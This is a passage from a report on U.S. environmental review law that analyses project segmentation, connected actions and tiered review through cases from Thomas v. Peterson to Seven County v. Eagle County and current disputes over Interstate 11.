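The Ninth Circuit based its decision on the road's purpose. The Forest Service called it a "logging road". In the EA, it gave timber access as the reason for building the road and rejected the option of doing nothing because that would not provide such access. It also claimed other benefits, such as motorised recreation and firewood gathering, but never argued that these alone would justify the road. The court held that the road and the sales met the second and third conditions. It thought they might also meet the first, because the two approved sales needed only the road to proceed.

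The Forest Service replied that the sales were too uncertain and too far off to study yet. Judge Sneed answered that if the sales were certain enough to justify the road, they were certain enough for the agency to analyse with it. An agency therefore cannot use a later project's benefits to justify the first one and then call the later project's harms speculative. The records also showed that staff were preparing an EA for at least one sale at the same time as the EA for the road.

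The Forest Service's better argument was its promise that the documents for each timber sale would cover the cumulative effects of that sale and everything before it. The three EAs already finished did not do this. The court thought that even a proper analysis would come too late, because building the road "swings the balance decidedly in favor of timber sales". Selling timber would be the only way to recover most of the road's cost.

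An example with invented figures, in millions of dollars, shows why. Suppose a long road would reach all the timber in a forest, and a short road would reach only the timber away from the river.

| Plan | Value of timber | Cost of road | Damage | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long road and all the sales | 6 | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| Short road and the sales away from the river | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No road and no sales | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

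The short road is the best plan and the long road is the worst. Suppose the agency builds the long road first, spending 4 and doing 1 in damage. Selling all the timber then brings in 6 and does 3 in further damage, for a gain of 3. Selling only the timber away from the river brings in 3 and does 0.5 in further damage, for a gain of 2.5. An honest study of the sales would report the full damage of 4, and officials who read it should still sell all the timber.

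Counting the timber sales' effects before approving the road would help more, because officials might then refuse the road. But if the study's purpose is to reach all the timber, the short road doesn't meet that purpose. Officials can choose the short road only if they can also change the sales. The court recognised this link when it wrote that the location and timing of the sales, and even whether to hold them, affected where and how to build the road.

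According to Hapke's article *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the case of that name was the first appellate ruling on CEQ's connected-action rule. The road was only a proposal when the court ordered a combined EIS, so the Forest Service could still have changed or abandoned it. Three years later, the Ninth Circuit found another NEPA violation in a road reconstruction and related timber sales in Montana (*Save the Yaak Comm. v. Block*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1988).

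### Four upgrades to one pipeline

In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014), the D.C. Circuit applied the rule to a project whose pieces were all alike. The Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company's line carried natural gas from western Pennsylvania to New Jersey. Its eastern leg, nearly 200 miles long, was almost entirely 24-inch pipe from the 1950s. Between 2010 and 2013, the company laid a 30-inch pipe beside it in four projects. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which must approve interstate gas pipelines, reviewed each project separately.

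| Project | Dates | New pipe on the eastern leg |
|---|---|---|
| 300 Line Project | Approved May 2010, finished November 2011 | About 130 miles |
| Northeast Supply Diversification Project | Application November 2010 | 6.8 miles |
| Northeast Project | Application March 2011, approval May 2012 | 40 miles |
| MPP Project | Application December 2011 | 7.9 miles |

The first project left seven gaps in the new pipe, and the other three projects filled them. The EA for the Northeast Project found no significant impact. Opponents said that this project alone had cleared 265 acres of forest and that the four projects together had permanently deforested 628 acres.

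The court found the projects physically connected because the eastern leg had no branches. Gas entered at one end, flowed through every new section and left beyond the other end. FERC argued that one end point was "no more logical than another". Judge Edwards replied that by this reasoning FERC could have approved the pipeline in one-foot sections. He distinguished the I-270 case near Washington, where drivers could join or leave the road network at many points.

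FERC also argued that the Northeast Project had its own utility because the company had signed separate contracts to sell the added capacity. But the customers' gas would use the whole line, and the company could have signed separate contracts for the capacity added by each hundred yards of pipe. The projects were also financially connected. The 300 Line Project added 350,000 dekatherms a day with about 130 miles of pipe (a dekatherm is roughly 1,000 cubic feet of gas), while the Northeast Project added 636,000 with 40 miles. FERC acknowledged in its order that the earlier work had made the later capacity much cheaper, and the company asked to combine the two projects' costs when setting its rates.

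The first segments of Route West helped the rest of the route in the same way. In most of the road cases, opponents had to argue that an early piece would make the next one more attractive, but here the company had said so itself to get a better price.

Timing mattered as much as the physical connection. While FERC was reviewing the Northeast Project, the first project was under construction, and FERC was also considering each of the other two for part of that time. The company said it had not originally planned a complete overhaul. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that FERC had to study the whole upgrade once the projects were clearly parts of it and commenters had pointed this out. The court added that the time gap would have supported separate reviews if the first project had been in service for a decade.

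A long gap between pieces is reasonable evidence that the first was useful without the second. It is weaker evidence that no better plan was lost, because the first pipe would still make the second cheaper ten years later. A company able to wait might also get separate reviews for work it had planned from the start.

The company had built the upgrades by the time the court ruled in June 2014. Judge Brown agreed with the result but thought that the segmentation ruling could therefore produce only a more thorough account of cumulative effects. She would have decided the case on cumulative effects alone and stayed out of "the murky waters of backwards-looking segmentation review". Judge Silberman joined the main opinion because it emphasized timing, but agreed that cumulative effects were the stronger ground.

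Brown's point about the remedy is persuasive. During the first review, FERC could have compared adding pipe with installing more powerful compressors along the whole leg, since both add capacity. By 2014, a joint study would mostly have documented tree clearing that had already happened.

### When the other pieces are private

A year later, the D.C. Circuit considered an oil pipeline that was also plainly a single project. The company Enbridge had built Flanagan South, which runs 593 miles from Illinois to Oklahoma, almost entirely over private land. A gas pipeline of that length would have needed FERC's approval from end to end, but no federal agency has to approve a domestic oil pipeline as a whole. Enbridge needed federal permission only for certain pieces:

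- 1.3 miles on two federally owned parcels beside the Mississippi and Arkansas rivers
- 12.3 miles of Indian land that the federal government manages in trust
- 1,950 water crossings, about 13.7 miles in all

The land and water crossings that federal agencies reviewed add up to less than 5 per cent of the route. The agencies wrote three environmental assessments for the land crossings, each limited to its own area. For the water crossings, the Army Corps of Engineers relied on a general permit for utility lines, which it had already studied at the national level. Nobody studied the pipeline as a whole. The Corps told the court that this was common, and estimated that companies had built 180 oil pipelines mainly over private land without such a study.

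The Sierra Club, an environmental group, argued that the federal approvals were connected to the rest of the pipeline, which could not operate without them. Judge Pillard held that the connected-actions rule stopped the government from splitting up its own actions. It required agencies to assemble the pieces of "an agency-action jigsaw puzzle", but not to include private actions. She also noted that CEQ mentioned private parties in its definition of cumulative impact but not in its definition of connected actions.

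The ruling leaves open how much of a mostly private project the government must review together. The Sierra Club accepted at oral argument that the rule covered only the federal pieces, and the court agreed. But the group had always demanded a study of the entire pipeline, so the court would not consider whether the agencies should have studied the federal pieces together. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2018) rejected another segmentation claim, about the 1,200-mile Dakota Access oil pipeline.

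The obstacle in Flanagan South was that no agency had authority over the farms between the crossings. Information was not lacking, because the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service had examined the whole route for its effects on two endangered species, the Indiana bat and the American burying beetle.

One good argument for limiting review in this way is that an agency with no power to move a pipeline on private land would otherwise spend years comparing routes it cannot choose. But control over 5 per cent of the mileage may give the government influence over much more of the route, because a pipeline has to cross the rivers in its path. Refusing a crossing, or moving it upstream, could change many miles of private route on either side. The scope of review would be better set by how much federal decisions could change the plan than by the percentage of land under federal control.

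Some courts have gone further when the federal part of a project exists only to serve a private part. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Alpine Lakes Protection Society v. U.S. Forest Service* summarises a case about an access road across a national forest to a timber company's land. The trial court held that the road and the logging were connected actions because the road's only purpose was to serve the company's operations. The Forest Service therefore had to consider the logging when it decided whether the road permit needed an EA or an EIS.

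*The Importance of Independence* (2015), a note by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes a Ninth Circuit case about an access road across federal land to a wind project on 12,000 acres of private land. The court held that the road permit did not require formal consultation under the Endangered Species Act because the road itself would not have significant effects.

### After CEQ withdrew its regulations

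When the Ninth Circuit decided *Thomas*, it regarded CEQ's regulations as binding because a presidential order required agencies to follow them. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit held in *Marin Audubon Society v. FAA* that CEQ had no authority to issue binding rules. The law firm Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) recounts that decision and President Trump's January 2025 order directing CEQ to rescind the regulations. CEQ's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) rescinded them effective 11 April 2025, and CEQ adopted it as final, without changes, on 8 January 2026.

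No government-wide definition of connected actions is now in force. The law firm Pillsbury describes agencies' own procedures as the main working framework. Some of these procedures, like the highway rule, still prohibit segmentation outright.

Other agencies had written their rules to supplement CEQ's, so those rules may leave a gap. Kranz and Perls report that CEQ advised agencies in February 2025 to use its 2020 regulations as a model. Those regulations kept the three conditions for connected actions but dropped the categories of cumulative and similar actions. An agency that followed the model closely would still have a test for whether actions depend on one another. CEQ also told agencies to avoid the concept of "cumulative" effects in their new rules.

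In September 2025 CEQ issued further guidance and a template for agency procedures. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews*, agencies need only consider the "proposed action at hand", and need not analyse the effects of projects that are separate in time or place. The guidance is not binding, and it does not settle a case like the gas pipeline. If a company submits four applications for one line, someone still has to decide whether the action at hand is the line or the latest application.

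The Department of Transportation's general NEPA order of July 2025, which is separate from the highway rule, lets each of the department's agencies determine the scope of a review, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *New NEPA Regulations Narrow Federal Review Requirements*. The order also does not require an agency to consider an effect merely because that effect would not have occurred without the agency's action.

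The older rulings are not equally exposed to the loss of the 1978 regulation:

- *Thomas* is the safest. The Ninth Circuit based its decision on its own precedents as well as CEQ's rule. In a 1974 case it had required joint review where it would be "irrational, or at least unwise" to begin one phase without the others. That ruling predates the regulation and rests on the statute.
- *Delaware Riverkeeper* has a mixed basis. The D.C. Circuit criticised FERC for ignoring CEQ's rule, which it said should govern the scope of review. But it also found that the pipeline upgrades failed two of the factors from the Los Angeles subway case, logical termini and independent utility.
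- *Alpine Lakes* is probably the weakest. The opinion, available on the legal database vLex, relied on the word "shall" in CEQ's rule to make all three categories mandatory.

The rule whose wording produced the limit in *Sierra Club* no longer exists, but this is unlikely to help opponents of private pipelines, because NEPA itself now defines a major federal action as one subject to substantial federal control and responsibility. That definition supports much the same limit. Even *Thomas* and *Delaware Riverkeeper* will have less force where judges follow *Seven County* and accept an agency's view of what counts as a separate project.

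### Foresight in California and length in Europe

California courts apply a different test to later phases under the state's own environmental review law. In *Laurel Heights Improvement Association v. Regents of the University of California* (1988), a university planned to move research laboratories into a building in a residential part of San Francisco. It could use only about 100,000 of the building's 354,000 square feet at first, because a state agency was leasing most of the rest. The university's report covered only this first phase, although the university had said it expected to take over the remaining space.

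The California Supreme Court held that a report must analyse a future expansion if the expansion is a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the initial project and is likely to change the project's scope or nature, or its environmental effects. The university's report did not meet this requirement, and the court also found its discussion of alternatives inadequate. The court let the existing laboratories stay while the university wrote a new report.

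The laboratories were useful without the extra space, so they might well have passed a test of independent utility. California's test works better for a useful first piece, like the bridge at the ferry landing, if the department already expects to build the approach. It gives less protection when nobody has thought about the next phase or officials keep their plans vague. An agency can also analyse an expansion's effects without comparing different plans for the whole project, though in this case the court required better work on both.

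Segmentation also arose under the European Union's 1985 directive on environmental assessment, which made an assessment compulsory for certain kinds of project, including lines for long-distance railway traffic. Spain was upgrading the railway along its Mediterranean coast and did not carry out the required assessment for a stretch of about 13 kilometres near Benicàssim. It argued that the work merely improved an existing line, and that a stretch that short was not a long-distance project.

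In *Commission v Spain* (C-227/01, 2004), the EU Court of Justice rejected both arguments. The stretch belonged to a line of roughly 250 kilometres, and part of it followed a new alignment. The court reasoned that if length alone were decisive, a government could divide any long railway into short sections and avoid assessing either the sections or the whole. This reasoning prevents governments from avoiding assessment by splitting a project, the European counterpart of staying below the threshold for an EIS, but it does not require anyone to compare routes for the whole line.

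## Programmatic and tiered review

An agency can compare routes for a whole line without first designing every mile if it reviews the project in two rounds. The first round settles broad questions, such as whether to build a road or a railway and which valley to use, and the second covers the details of each piece. The department that compared Routes West and East and then built the better one in stages roughly followed this process.

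Programmatic review covers a policy, programme, plan or group of related actions instead of a single project. In tiering, an agency makes the broad choices in a first study and relies on that study in later ones. The Department of Transportation calls tiering "a form of programmatic environmental documentation", but a programmatic study need not be followed by later studies. For example, an agency that adopts a national policy on weedkiller along railway lines might write only one study.

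A programmatic study doesn't have to compare plans, such as a road and a railway, either. If a forest agency has 200 culverts to replace, it can work out once how much sediment a typical job releases and cite the result 200 times. The department's definition of "programmatic approaches" covers this because it includes anything that reduces project-by-project reviews, avoids repeating the same discussion, or limits each level of review to issues that are ready for analysis. Such approaches help with adding up effects.

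### A highway review in two tiers

Paragraph (g) of the highway rule, 23 CFR 771.111, allows tiering for major transportation actions but does not require it. On the thirty-mile corridor between two cities, a tiered review would go roughly like this:

1. The department states a purpose that the rival plans can meet, such as moving people between the two cities.
2. Tier one compares the major alternatives on broad issues: general location, mode of transport, and effects on land use and air quality across the area. At this stage the road is a wide band on a map.
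3. After public comment, the Federal Highway Administration issues a final EIS and a record of decision, which gives its choice and the reasons. Unless the approving official specifies otherwise, this counts as acceptance of the general location and concept. It does not commit the agency to pay for construction.
4. The department divides the chosen corridor into sections. Each must meet the three conditions against segmentation.
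5. Tier two studies each section's effects, costs and mitigation in detail.

Suppose the agency chooses the road at tier one. The reviewer of the first two-mile widening can then reasonably leave out the railway, because the agency has already compared the two over the full thirty miles and the public can read the comparison. In a segmented review, the same omission would be a serious fault. Even in a tiered review, whether the omission is justified depends on the quality of the earlier comparison. The rule also allows an EA for tier one, which would leave little room to compare a road with a railway.

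### What reopens the first tier

In 2023 Congress added a provision to NEPA, 42 U.S.C. 4336b, that lets an agency rely on the analysis in a programmatic document when it later reviews related actions, provided that judicial review of the document was available. For five years, the agency may do this without reviewing the analysis again, unless substantial new circumstances or information about the significance of adverse effects bear on it. After five years, the agency must first re-evaluate the analysis and any underlying assumption to ensure that reliance remains valid.

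The document does not expire after five years. The highway rule similarly requires the applicant to re-evaluate the tier-one document, in consultation with the federal agency, if tier two comes five or more years later. A careful re-evaluation would check the traffic forecasts and cost estimates as well as the list of species.

The agency must also supplement an EIS whenever project changes or new information would result in significant environmental impacts that the EIS did not evaluate. This requirement protects people better against unexpected harm than against a missed opportunity. If surveyors find a rare salamander during tier two, the agency may have to supplement the EIS. If railway construction becomes 30 per cent cheaper, that could change which plan is best, but it may not require a supplement because the road would do no more damage than before.

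A railway that got a full evaluation at tier one has a second advantage. If the agency fully evaluated an alternative in the final EIS, it can later approve that alternative by revising its record of decision, without supplementing the study. The department would still need the will and the money to switch, but it wouldn't have to start again. The agency can't use this shortcut for an alternative it dismissed in a paragraph at tier one.

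### When an agency must study a programme

The highway rule lets the agency choose whether to tier, but NEPA can require a programme-level study. The leading early case is *Scientists' Institute for Public Information v. AEC* (D.C. Cir. 1973), which concerned breeder reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission was willing to write an EIS for individual facilities, but argued that a study of the entire programme would be speculative because commercial breeder reactors were years away.

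The D.C. Circuit replied that NEPA requires reasonable forecasting. It saw that the study had to come late enough for officials to know something useful, and early enough for them to act on it. To find that moment, the court considered:

- how likely the technology was to become commercially feasible, and how soon
- how much information already existed about its effects and about the alternatives
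- how far the programme was making irretrievable commitments and closing off options
- how severe the effects would be if the technology succeeded.

These are good questions for protecting whole-plan alternatives. The second reflects the fact that a study written too soon will have little in it, and the third is directly about foreclosure.

Three years later, in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court barred judges from using a similar balancing test to require an EIS before a proposal exists. Environmental groups wanted a regional EIS on coal development in the northern Great Plains. The Interior Department had proposed a national leasing programme, and officials were considering individual mines and related projects, but nobody had proposed a plan for the region. The Court held that without such a plan, a regional EIS had nothing to cover. The breeder programme probably still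 needed an EIS under this rule, since the Commission was already running it and asking Congress for money each year.

TRB reads *Kleppe* as requiring an EIS only when an agency has made a final decision. That seems too late, because a study finished after the decision cannot inform it, and under the statute a proposal can exist while an agency is still preparing to decide. TRB's example of a $2.5 million federal grant to study extensions to Baltimore's light rail line is more convincing. The grant did not make the extensions subject to NEPA, because the federal agency had not yet decided to help design or build them.

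*Kleppe* also helps opponents of segmentation. When several proposals with cumulative or synergistic effects on a region are pending before an agency at the same time, the agency must consider their environmental consequences together. The Court left the choice of region largely to the agency's expertise. A department that applied for all fifteen widenings on the thirty-mile corridor at once would have trouble justifying fifteen isolated reviews, but if it applied for one each year, only one proposal would be pending at a time.

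The Court added that an agency could approve one project with its own complete EIS before finishing the comprehensive study of the others, then count that project's effects in the study. It reasoned that approving one mine or lease did not commit officials to approving any others. That may be true of mines in separate valleys, but it is much less convincing for the first segment of Route West, because building it makes the rest of the route cheaper.

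Justice Marshall, dissenting in part, objected that judges would have to wait for a proposal even when they could see that the agency needed to start its study sooner. Once there was a proposal, the only remedy might be to halt the project while the agency finished the study. His objection is strong where planning itself narrows the options. But the majority had a practical concern that if courts could order a study of anything an agency was considering, officials might have to write an EIS on ideas they would soon drop.

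### Too early, then too late

Under tiered review, officials can defer an issue at tier one by saying that it depends on site details, then say at tier two that the corridor has already been chosen. In that case, nobody studies the issue while the answer could still affect the choice of plan.

This can happen with Routes West and East even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose tier one uses average figures for the land in each corridor and puts West's damage at 25 instead of 60. West then appears to cost 125 in total, against 130 for East, so the department chooses West. It leaves the wetland survey to tier two, and the survey finds the full damage of 60. If nobody has built anything, East is still better by 30, and the department should switch as long as the extra study and delay cost less than that.

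Tiering is much safer than segmentation at this point, because switching to the better plan would only require revising documents. But this advantage disappears if the department surveys and builds one segment at a time. If it started from the easy end, it would discover the damage only after finishing three segments. Even a court order to reopen tier one would then come too late for East.

The remedy is to survey the wetland at tier one because, although it is a site-specific detail, it determines the route. A department should therefore study at tier one whatever could plausibly change the choice of corridor, and leave the rest, such as drainage at a junction that both routes share, to tier two.

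Opponents can face the same timing problem in court. If they sue after tier one, the agency may answer that it has not made a final decision, but if they wait, they may lose the right to sue. The Federal Highway Administration can publish a notice that gives challengers 150 days to sue, even over a first-tier decision. It announced its tier-one actions on the Sonoran Corridor, a proposed road south of Tucson's airport, as final.

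Under section 4336b, enacted in 2023, an agency may rely on a programmatic document only if judicial review of it was available. If a government lawyer persuades a court that nobody can challenge the first-tier document yet, opponents may therefore gain an argument against relying on it later. It is uncertain how far courts will accept that argument, since an appeal can fail for reasons specific to the people who brought it.

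### Interstate 81 and a promise about tier two

Interstate 81 runs 325 miles through Virginia. The Federal Highway Administration and the state used a tiered review to determine what improvements the road needed through 2035, according to *Federal court decision provides further support for use of tiered NEPA studies*, a Mondaq legal article on the trial court's 2009 ruling for the agencies. Midpage's case summary *Shenandoah Valley Network v. J. Capka* (2012) dates the tier-one decision to 2007. The agencies chose a concept for the entire corridor, with limited lane additions, and planned to study eight sections in tier two.

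Environmental and preservation groups appealed, fearing that the corridor-wide concept would rule out environmentally friendly alternatives for particular sections, according to Justia's *Zoning, Planning & Land Use Opinion Summaries*. Wilkinson (2012) wrote the Fourth Circuit's opinion in *Shenandoah Valley Network v. Capka*, which dismissed the appeal and held that the groups had misunderstood the agencies' position. The agencies had committed, in a formal agreement filed in the case, to consider site-specific alternatives at tier two, so there was no live dispute to decide.

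This helped the groups because they could hold the agencies to the agreement later. If officials refused to consider a narrower road on one of the eight sections, the groups could cite both the agreement and the court's reliance on it. But the agreement protected only alternatives that fit inside a section, such as an extra lane for lorries on a steep hill or a redesigned junction.

According to Midpage, the groups had also argued that the agencies should not have made their tier-one decision while a freight rail study was under way. A railway that took lorries off the interstate would need to run through most or all of the corridor, so tier one was the natural time to compare it with adding lanes. A promise to keep an open mind on each section could not replace that comparison. The court dismissed the case without deciding whether the agencies should have waited.

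### The Bonner Bridge and the plan that could not come in parts

The Bonner Bridge carried North Carolina Highway 12 across Oregon Inlet to Hatteras Island. South of the bridge, the road ran through a wildlife refuge on a narrow strip of sand, where storms repeatedly damaged it. The agencies could build a new bridge next to the old one and deal with the road through the refuge later, or bypass the refuge with a bridge about 17 miles long through Pamlico Sound.

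They chose the short bridge as a first phase and would decide what to do with the refuge road in later phases, depending on how the shoreline moved. Two conservation groups challenged the plan, partly as unlawful segmentation, in *Defenders of Wildlife v. North Carolina Department of Transportation*, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit decided in 2014. A new bridge that came ashore in the refuge would lead to the next phase being located there too.

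The court rejected the NEPA claims but revived a claim under section 4(f), which protects parks and wildlife refuges. Although the agencies had phased the construction, they had a good answer on segmentation because their environmental study covered both the long bridge and the road through the refuge. The study was a single EIS with later phases, not a formal two-tier review, but it did what tier one should do by letting people compare the rival plans before officials approved the first phase.

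The case also shows that budget limits can determine which plan is chosen, even after a fair comparison. A state can build a short bridge this decade and pay for the refuge road in the next. The long bridge across the sound would be useless until finished, so the state would have to fund it all at once, and officials rejected it largely for that reason. Suppose the long bridge costs 100 now, and the phased plan costs 30 now and 90 later. The phased plan costs more in total, ignoring the benefit of paying later, but a department that can raise only 40 today will choose it. A better study would not remove that constraint, and the department would need to borrow, or save up while the old bridge aged.

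The later phases did leave some choice. The state settled with the groups in 2015, and in 2022 it opened a second bridge, more than two miles long, that carries the road over the sound to bypass a badly eroding stretch near the village of Rodanthe. This was better than rebuilding the road in the same place, although most of the road through the refuge remains.

### Interstate 11 and a first tier in doubt

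Arizona's plan for Interstate 11 is a current test of tiering. The freeway would run about 280 miles from Nogales, on the Mexican border, to Wickenburg, north-west of Phoenix. The state and the Federal Highway Administration started tier one in 2016 and finished it in November 2021. The Arizona Transportation Board (2025) describes the result as a 2,000-foot-wide corridor where the road could go, with two options in southern Arizona.

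One of those two options would use the existing Interstates 19 and 10, probably with a wider freeway through Tucson. The other would go west of the city, near Saguaro National Park and through land that has been off limits to development since the 1980s so that wildlife can cross it. According to Arizona Capitol Times' *An embattled I-11* (2026), officials at one point labelled the western route as preferred.

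Four conservation groups sued in April 2022. The Coalition for Sonoran Desert Protection's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment and Injunctive Relief* (2022) challenged the choice of corridor under NEPA and section 4(f), among other laws. The agencies argued that the suit was premature because they had not decided where to put the road. Judge Hinderaker disagreed because the Federal Highway Administration had already decided that two national monuments, Ironwood Forest and Sonoran Desert, did not qualify for special consideration under federal law, and tier two might never revisit that decision (Fischer, 2023).

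This is a better approach to timing than asking whether the whole project is final, because tier one always leaves something open and an agency could always call the project unfinished. A judge can ask whether officials have made a final decision on the issue in the complaint. If they have, people should be able to challenge it before anyone designs a road based on that decision.

The agencies then agreed to re-evaluate tier one and its effects on protected species. *Coalition for Sonoran Desert Protection v. Federal Highway Administration* (2025), a January order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, puts the case on hold while they do so. They may not start any tier-two review of the corridor until they finish. In March 2026 they told the court that they expected to complete the re-evaluation in the autumn but could not give a date for a final report.

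Because of the wait, tier two is unlikely to begin before the tier-one decision turns five in November 2026, when the five-year rule would have required the agencies to re-evaluate the first tier anyway. The present re-evaluation may satisfy that requirement if it examines the underlying assumptions as well as the disputed parks and species.

Some Arizona politicians want to move ahead with the northern part of the road. A 2026 bill, summarised in the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB2601*, would make the state transportation department ask for "segmentation" of the stretch between Casa Grande and Wickenburg. Its sponsor, Representative Matt Gress, argued that the main dispute concerned the south. In August, Senator Mark Kelly asked the Federal Highway Administration whether the northern sections could proceed separately. He suggested that they may be useful even if nobody builds the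 road south of Casa Grande, and asked how the agency would check termini, utility and the preservation of alternatives (Senator Kelly's office, 2026).

Whether the split would do harm depends on which alternatives are still undecided. A northern road that met Interstate 10 at Casa Grande might leave both routes around Tucson open, since drivers could continue on the existing interstate in either case. If the dispute were only about those routes, a separate northern review could make sense.

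But opponents also question the corridor as a whole. Sandy Bahr of the Sierra Club told legislators that the suit also covers the north, where the route runs beside the Sonoran Desert National Monument, and that it accuses officials of failing to consider rail. If rail is a serious alternative to the full freeway, building the northern half first could hurt its chances, just as the first segments of West hurt East's, even with Casa Grande as a logical terminus.

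Kelly also asked which parts of tier one remain usable, and whether the answer differs between north and south. It should differ, since a mistake about a park near Tucson need not invalidate the traffic model for Buckeye, about 100 miles away. But a failure to compare road with rail would affect every section, because tier-two reviewers would assume the comparison had already been made.

### The cost of asking first

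Critics of large early studies can cite Interstate 11. Kelly's office says tier one took six years and cost about $20 million, and the exact route is still undecided. Some of the work will be out of date before anyone uses it. Officials may also spend years comparing plans for roads that the state never builds, which is the waste the Supreme Court tried to avoid in *Kleppe*.

The price of the study is a weak objection. Arizona Capitol Times gives an estimated construction cost of $3.1 billion to $7.3 billion, and $20 million is less than 1 per cent of that. If tier one led officials to a plan that saved even 1 per cent, the study would pay for itself. It can also save money later, because the reviewers of each section do not have to compare road with rail again. The Department of Transportation lists this among the savings it hopes to get from programmatic approaches.

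Delay is a far more serious cost than consultants' fees. If a road would bring $100 million a year in net benefits, five years of delay would cost about $500 million. A two-year study that considered three serious plans could therefore be better than a six-year study that considered ten. Agencies could also meet NEPA's two-year deadline more easily if tier one included only the facts that might change the broad choice.

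How much a study delays a project depends on what else is holding it up. According to the Arizona Transportation Board, there was no money in May 2025 to buy land for Interstate 11 or build it in Arizona. Even if the tier one study had taken half as long, the road would not have been built by then. The years before a state has construction money are a good time to compare whole plans, since officials who choose a different plan have few contracts to cancel and no finished road to abandon.

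## How far courts defer to an agency's choice of scope

When an agency reviews a plan one section at a time, opponents can ask a court to make it review the whole plan. Their chances depend on the legal tests and on how closely the judge examines the agency's choice of scope. Since the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* on 29 May 2025, judges have had to defer more to agencies.

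### An oil railway in Utah

A group of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to connect the oil-producing Uinta Basin to the national rail network. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that licenses railways, approved the line after writing an EIS of more than 3,600 pages. In the EIS, the Board noted that the railway might lead to more drilling in the basin and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but it did not fully analyse either.

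Environmental groups and a Colorado county challenged the approval (ELR, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*). The D.C. Circuit ruled for them, holding that the Board should have studied the drilling and refining because both were foreseeable results of the railway. In the Supreme Court, the federal government, the US Chamber of Commerce, and oil, gas and mining companies sided with the railway's backers, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program (2025).

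The Supreme Court reversed the D.C. Circuit's decision 8–0, with Justice Gorsuch taking no part. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the D.C. Circuit erred by not giving the Board the substantial deference that NEPA cases require and by making it consider the effects of projects "separate in time or place" from the railway.

Justice Kavanaugh wrote for five justices that an agency has to make many judgments about how much to study and in what detail, and that courts should accept those judgments if they are reasonable. He added that a flaw in an EIS does not necessarily justify cancelling the approval, unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project after a fuller study. This could hurt opponents of segmentation even when a court agrees that the EIS was flawed, because a department that has already decided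 on a road can say it would have approved the first two miles anyway.

The Court distinguished a project's own effects from those of separate projects. If the railway polluted a river, the Board would have to consider harm to fish many miles downstream, but it did not have to study a new oil well that somebody else might drill because the railway existed.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, agreed with the result for a narrower reason. The Board had no legal power to reject a railway on the ground that the oil it carried would cause harm, so NEPA did not make the Board responsible for that harm. This reasoning would not help an agency that controls every piece of a plan and chooses to review the pieces separately.

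Lawyers disagreed about how much the decision changed. Holland & Hart called it a "game-changer" in *SCOTUS Reins In NEPA* (2025), while Perkins Coie wrote in *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* that it broke little new ground but would be useful as a recent 8–0 endorsement of earlier precedents. If Perkins Coie is right, most of the older segmentation cases should still be good law.

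### Other projects and pieces of the same project

In *Seven County*, the Court decided whether an agency must study the effects of other people's projects. The wells and refineries were not part of the railway, and the Board licensed neither. The Court therefore did not have to decide when two pieces of work count as one project, which is the usual question in a segmentation case.

The phrase "separate in time or place" does not settle that question either, because taken literally it would justify almost any division. Fifteen two-mile widenings along one corridor are all in different places, and a department could build them in different years. The four upgrades that the D.C. Circuit treated as one gas pipeline project in 2014 would also count as separate.

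The Supreme Court did not go that far. It recognised that projects can be interrelated, and used a ski resort as an example. Suppose a company needs one federal permit for chairlifts and another for a lodge at the bottom. The two would stand on different ground and might open a year apart, but skiers would use them together. If the company chose a different slope, it would have to move both, so an agency that reviewed only the lodge could not usefully compare slopes.

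But the Court also told judges to defer to agencies on where to draw such lines. A judge can probably still ask whether a division makes sense, but should accept any reasonable answer, even if the judge would have drawn the line elsewhere. Later cases will determine what counts as reasonable.

Road cases have an additional protection because the Department of Transportation's own rule sets three conditions against segmentation, and a judge can hold the department to them without inventing a test. Courts will still defer to the department on questions such as whether a junction is a logical terminus, but the department must address those questions.

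### What lower courts did next

The D.C. Circuit applied *Seven County* to a divided pipeline within months, in *Sierra Club v. FERC* (2025). The pipeline would carry gas more than 150 miles across Texas to Mexico. The company needed FERC's approval only for about 1,000 feet at the border, roughly a tenth of 1 per cent of the route. FERC reviewed that stretch and left out the effects of the rest, and the court upheld its decision.

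The border stretch would be useless without the rest of the pipeline, so it could hardly pass a test of independent utility. But FERC had concluded that the rest of the line was outside its authority, so it had not divided its own work. The decision resembles the earlier one on the Flanagan South oil pipeline and is a weaker precedent for an agency that controls the whole project.

By December, judges were following the Supreme Court's instruction, according to Thomas (2025) in *Thus Far, Lower Courts are Honoring the Supreme Court’s NEPA Course Correction*. Consistent with that, a federal judge cited *Seven County* the next March in upholding the review of a $20 million grant for a road through a protected watershed near Gulfport, Mississippi, according to Bloomberg Law's *Road Expansion Project Though Mississippi Watershed Can Proceed* (2026). The department's EA had considered whether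 the road would encourage urban sprawl, so the judge did not need to excuse a complete omission of that issue.

The National Association of Environmental Professionals counts how often agencies win. For 2025, NAEP gives these results:

| Type of review | Agency won | Agency partly won | Agency lost | Success rate, counting only full wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
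| EA | 9 | 4 | 2 | 60% |
| EIS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 83% |

The EIS figures are slightly inconsistent. Twelve full wins out of 14 would be 86 per cent, not 83 per cent, which would fit ten out of 12. The sample is also only about 30 cases, so a few different results would change the percentages considerably.

The count is also weak evidence about segmentation. It covers NEPA claims of every kind, and some of the decisions came before *Seven County*. The cases that reach court are not a random sample either, because opponents may drop weak claims once they expect judges to defer. If they do, agencies could win the same share of cases as before while more of their inadequate reviews stand.

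### Soil, a lease and 430 trees

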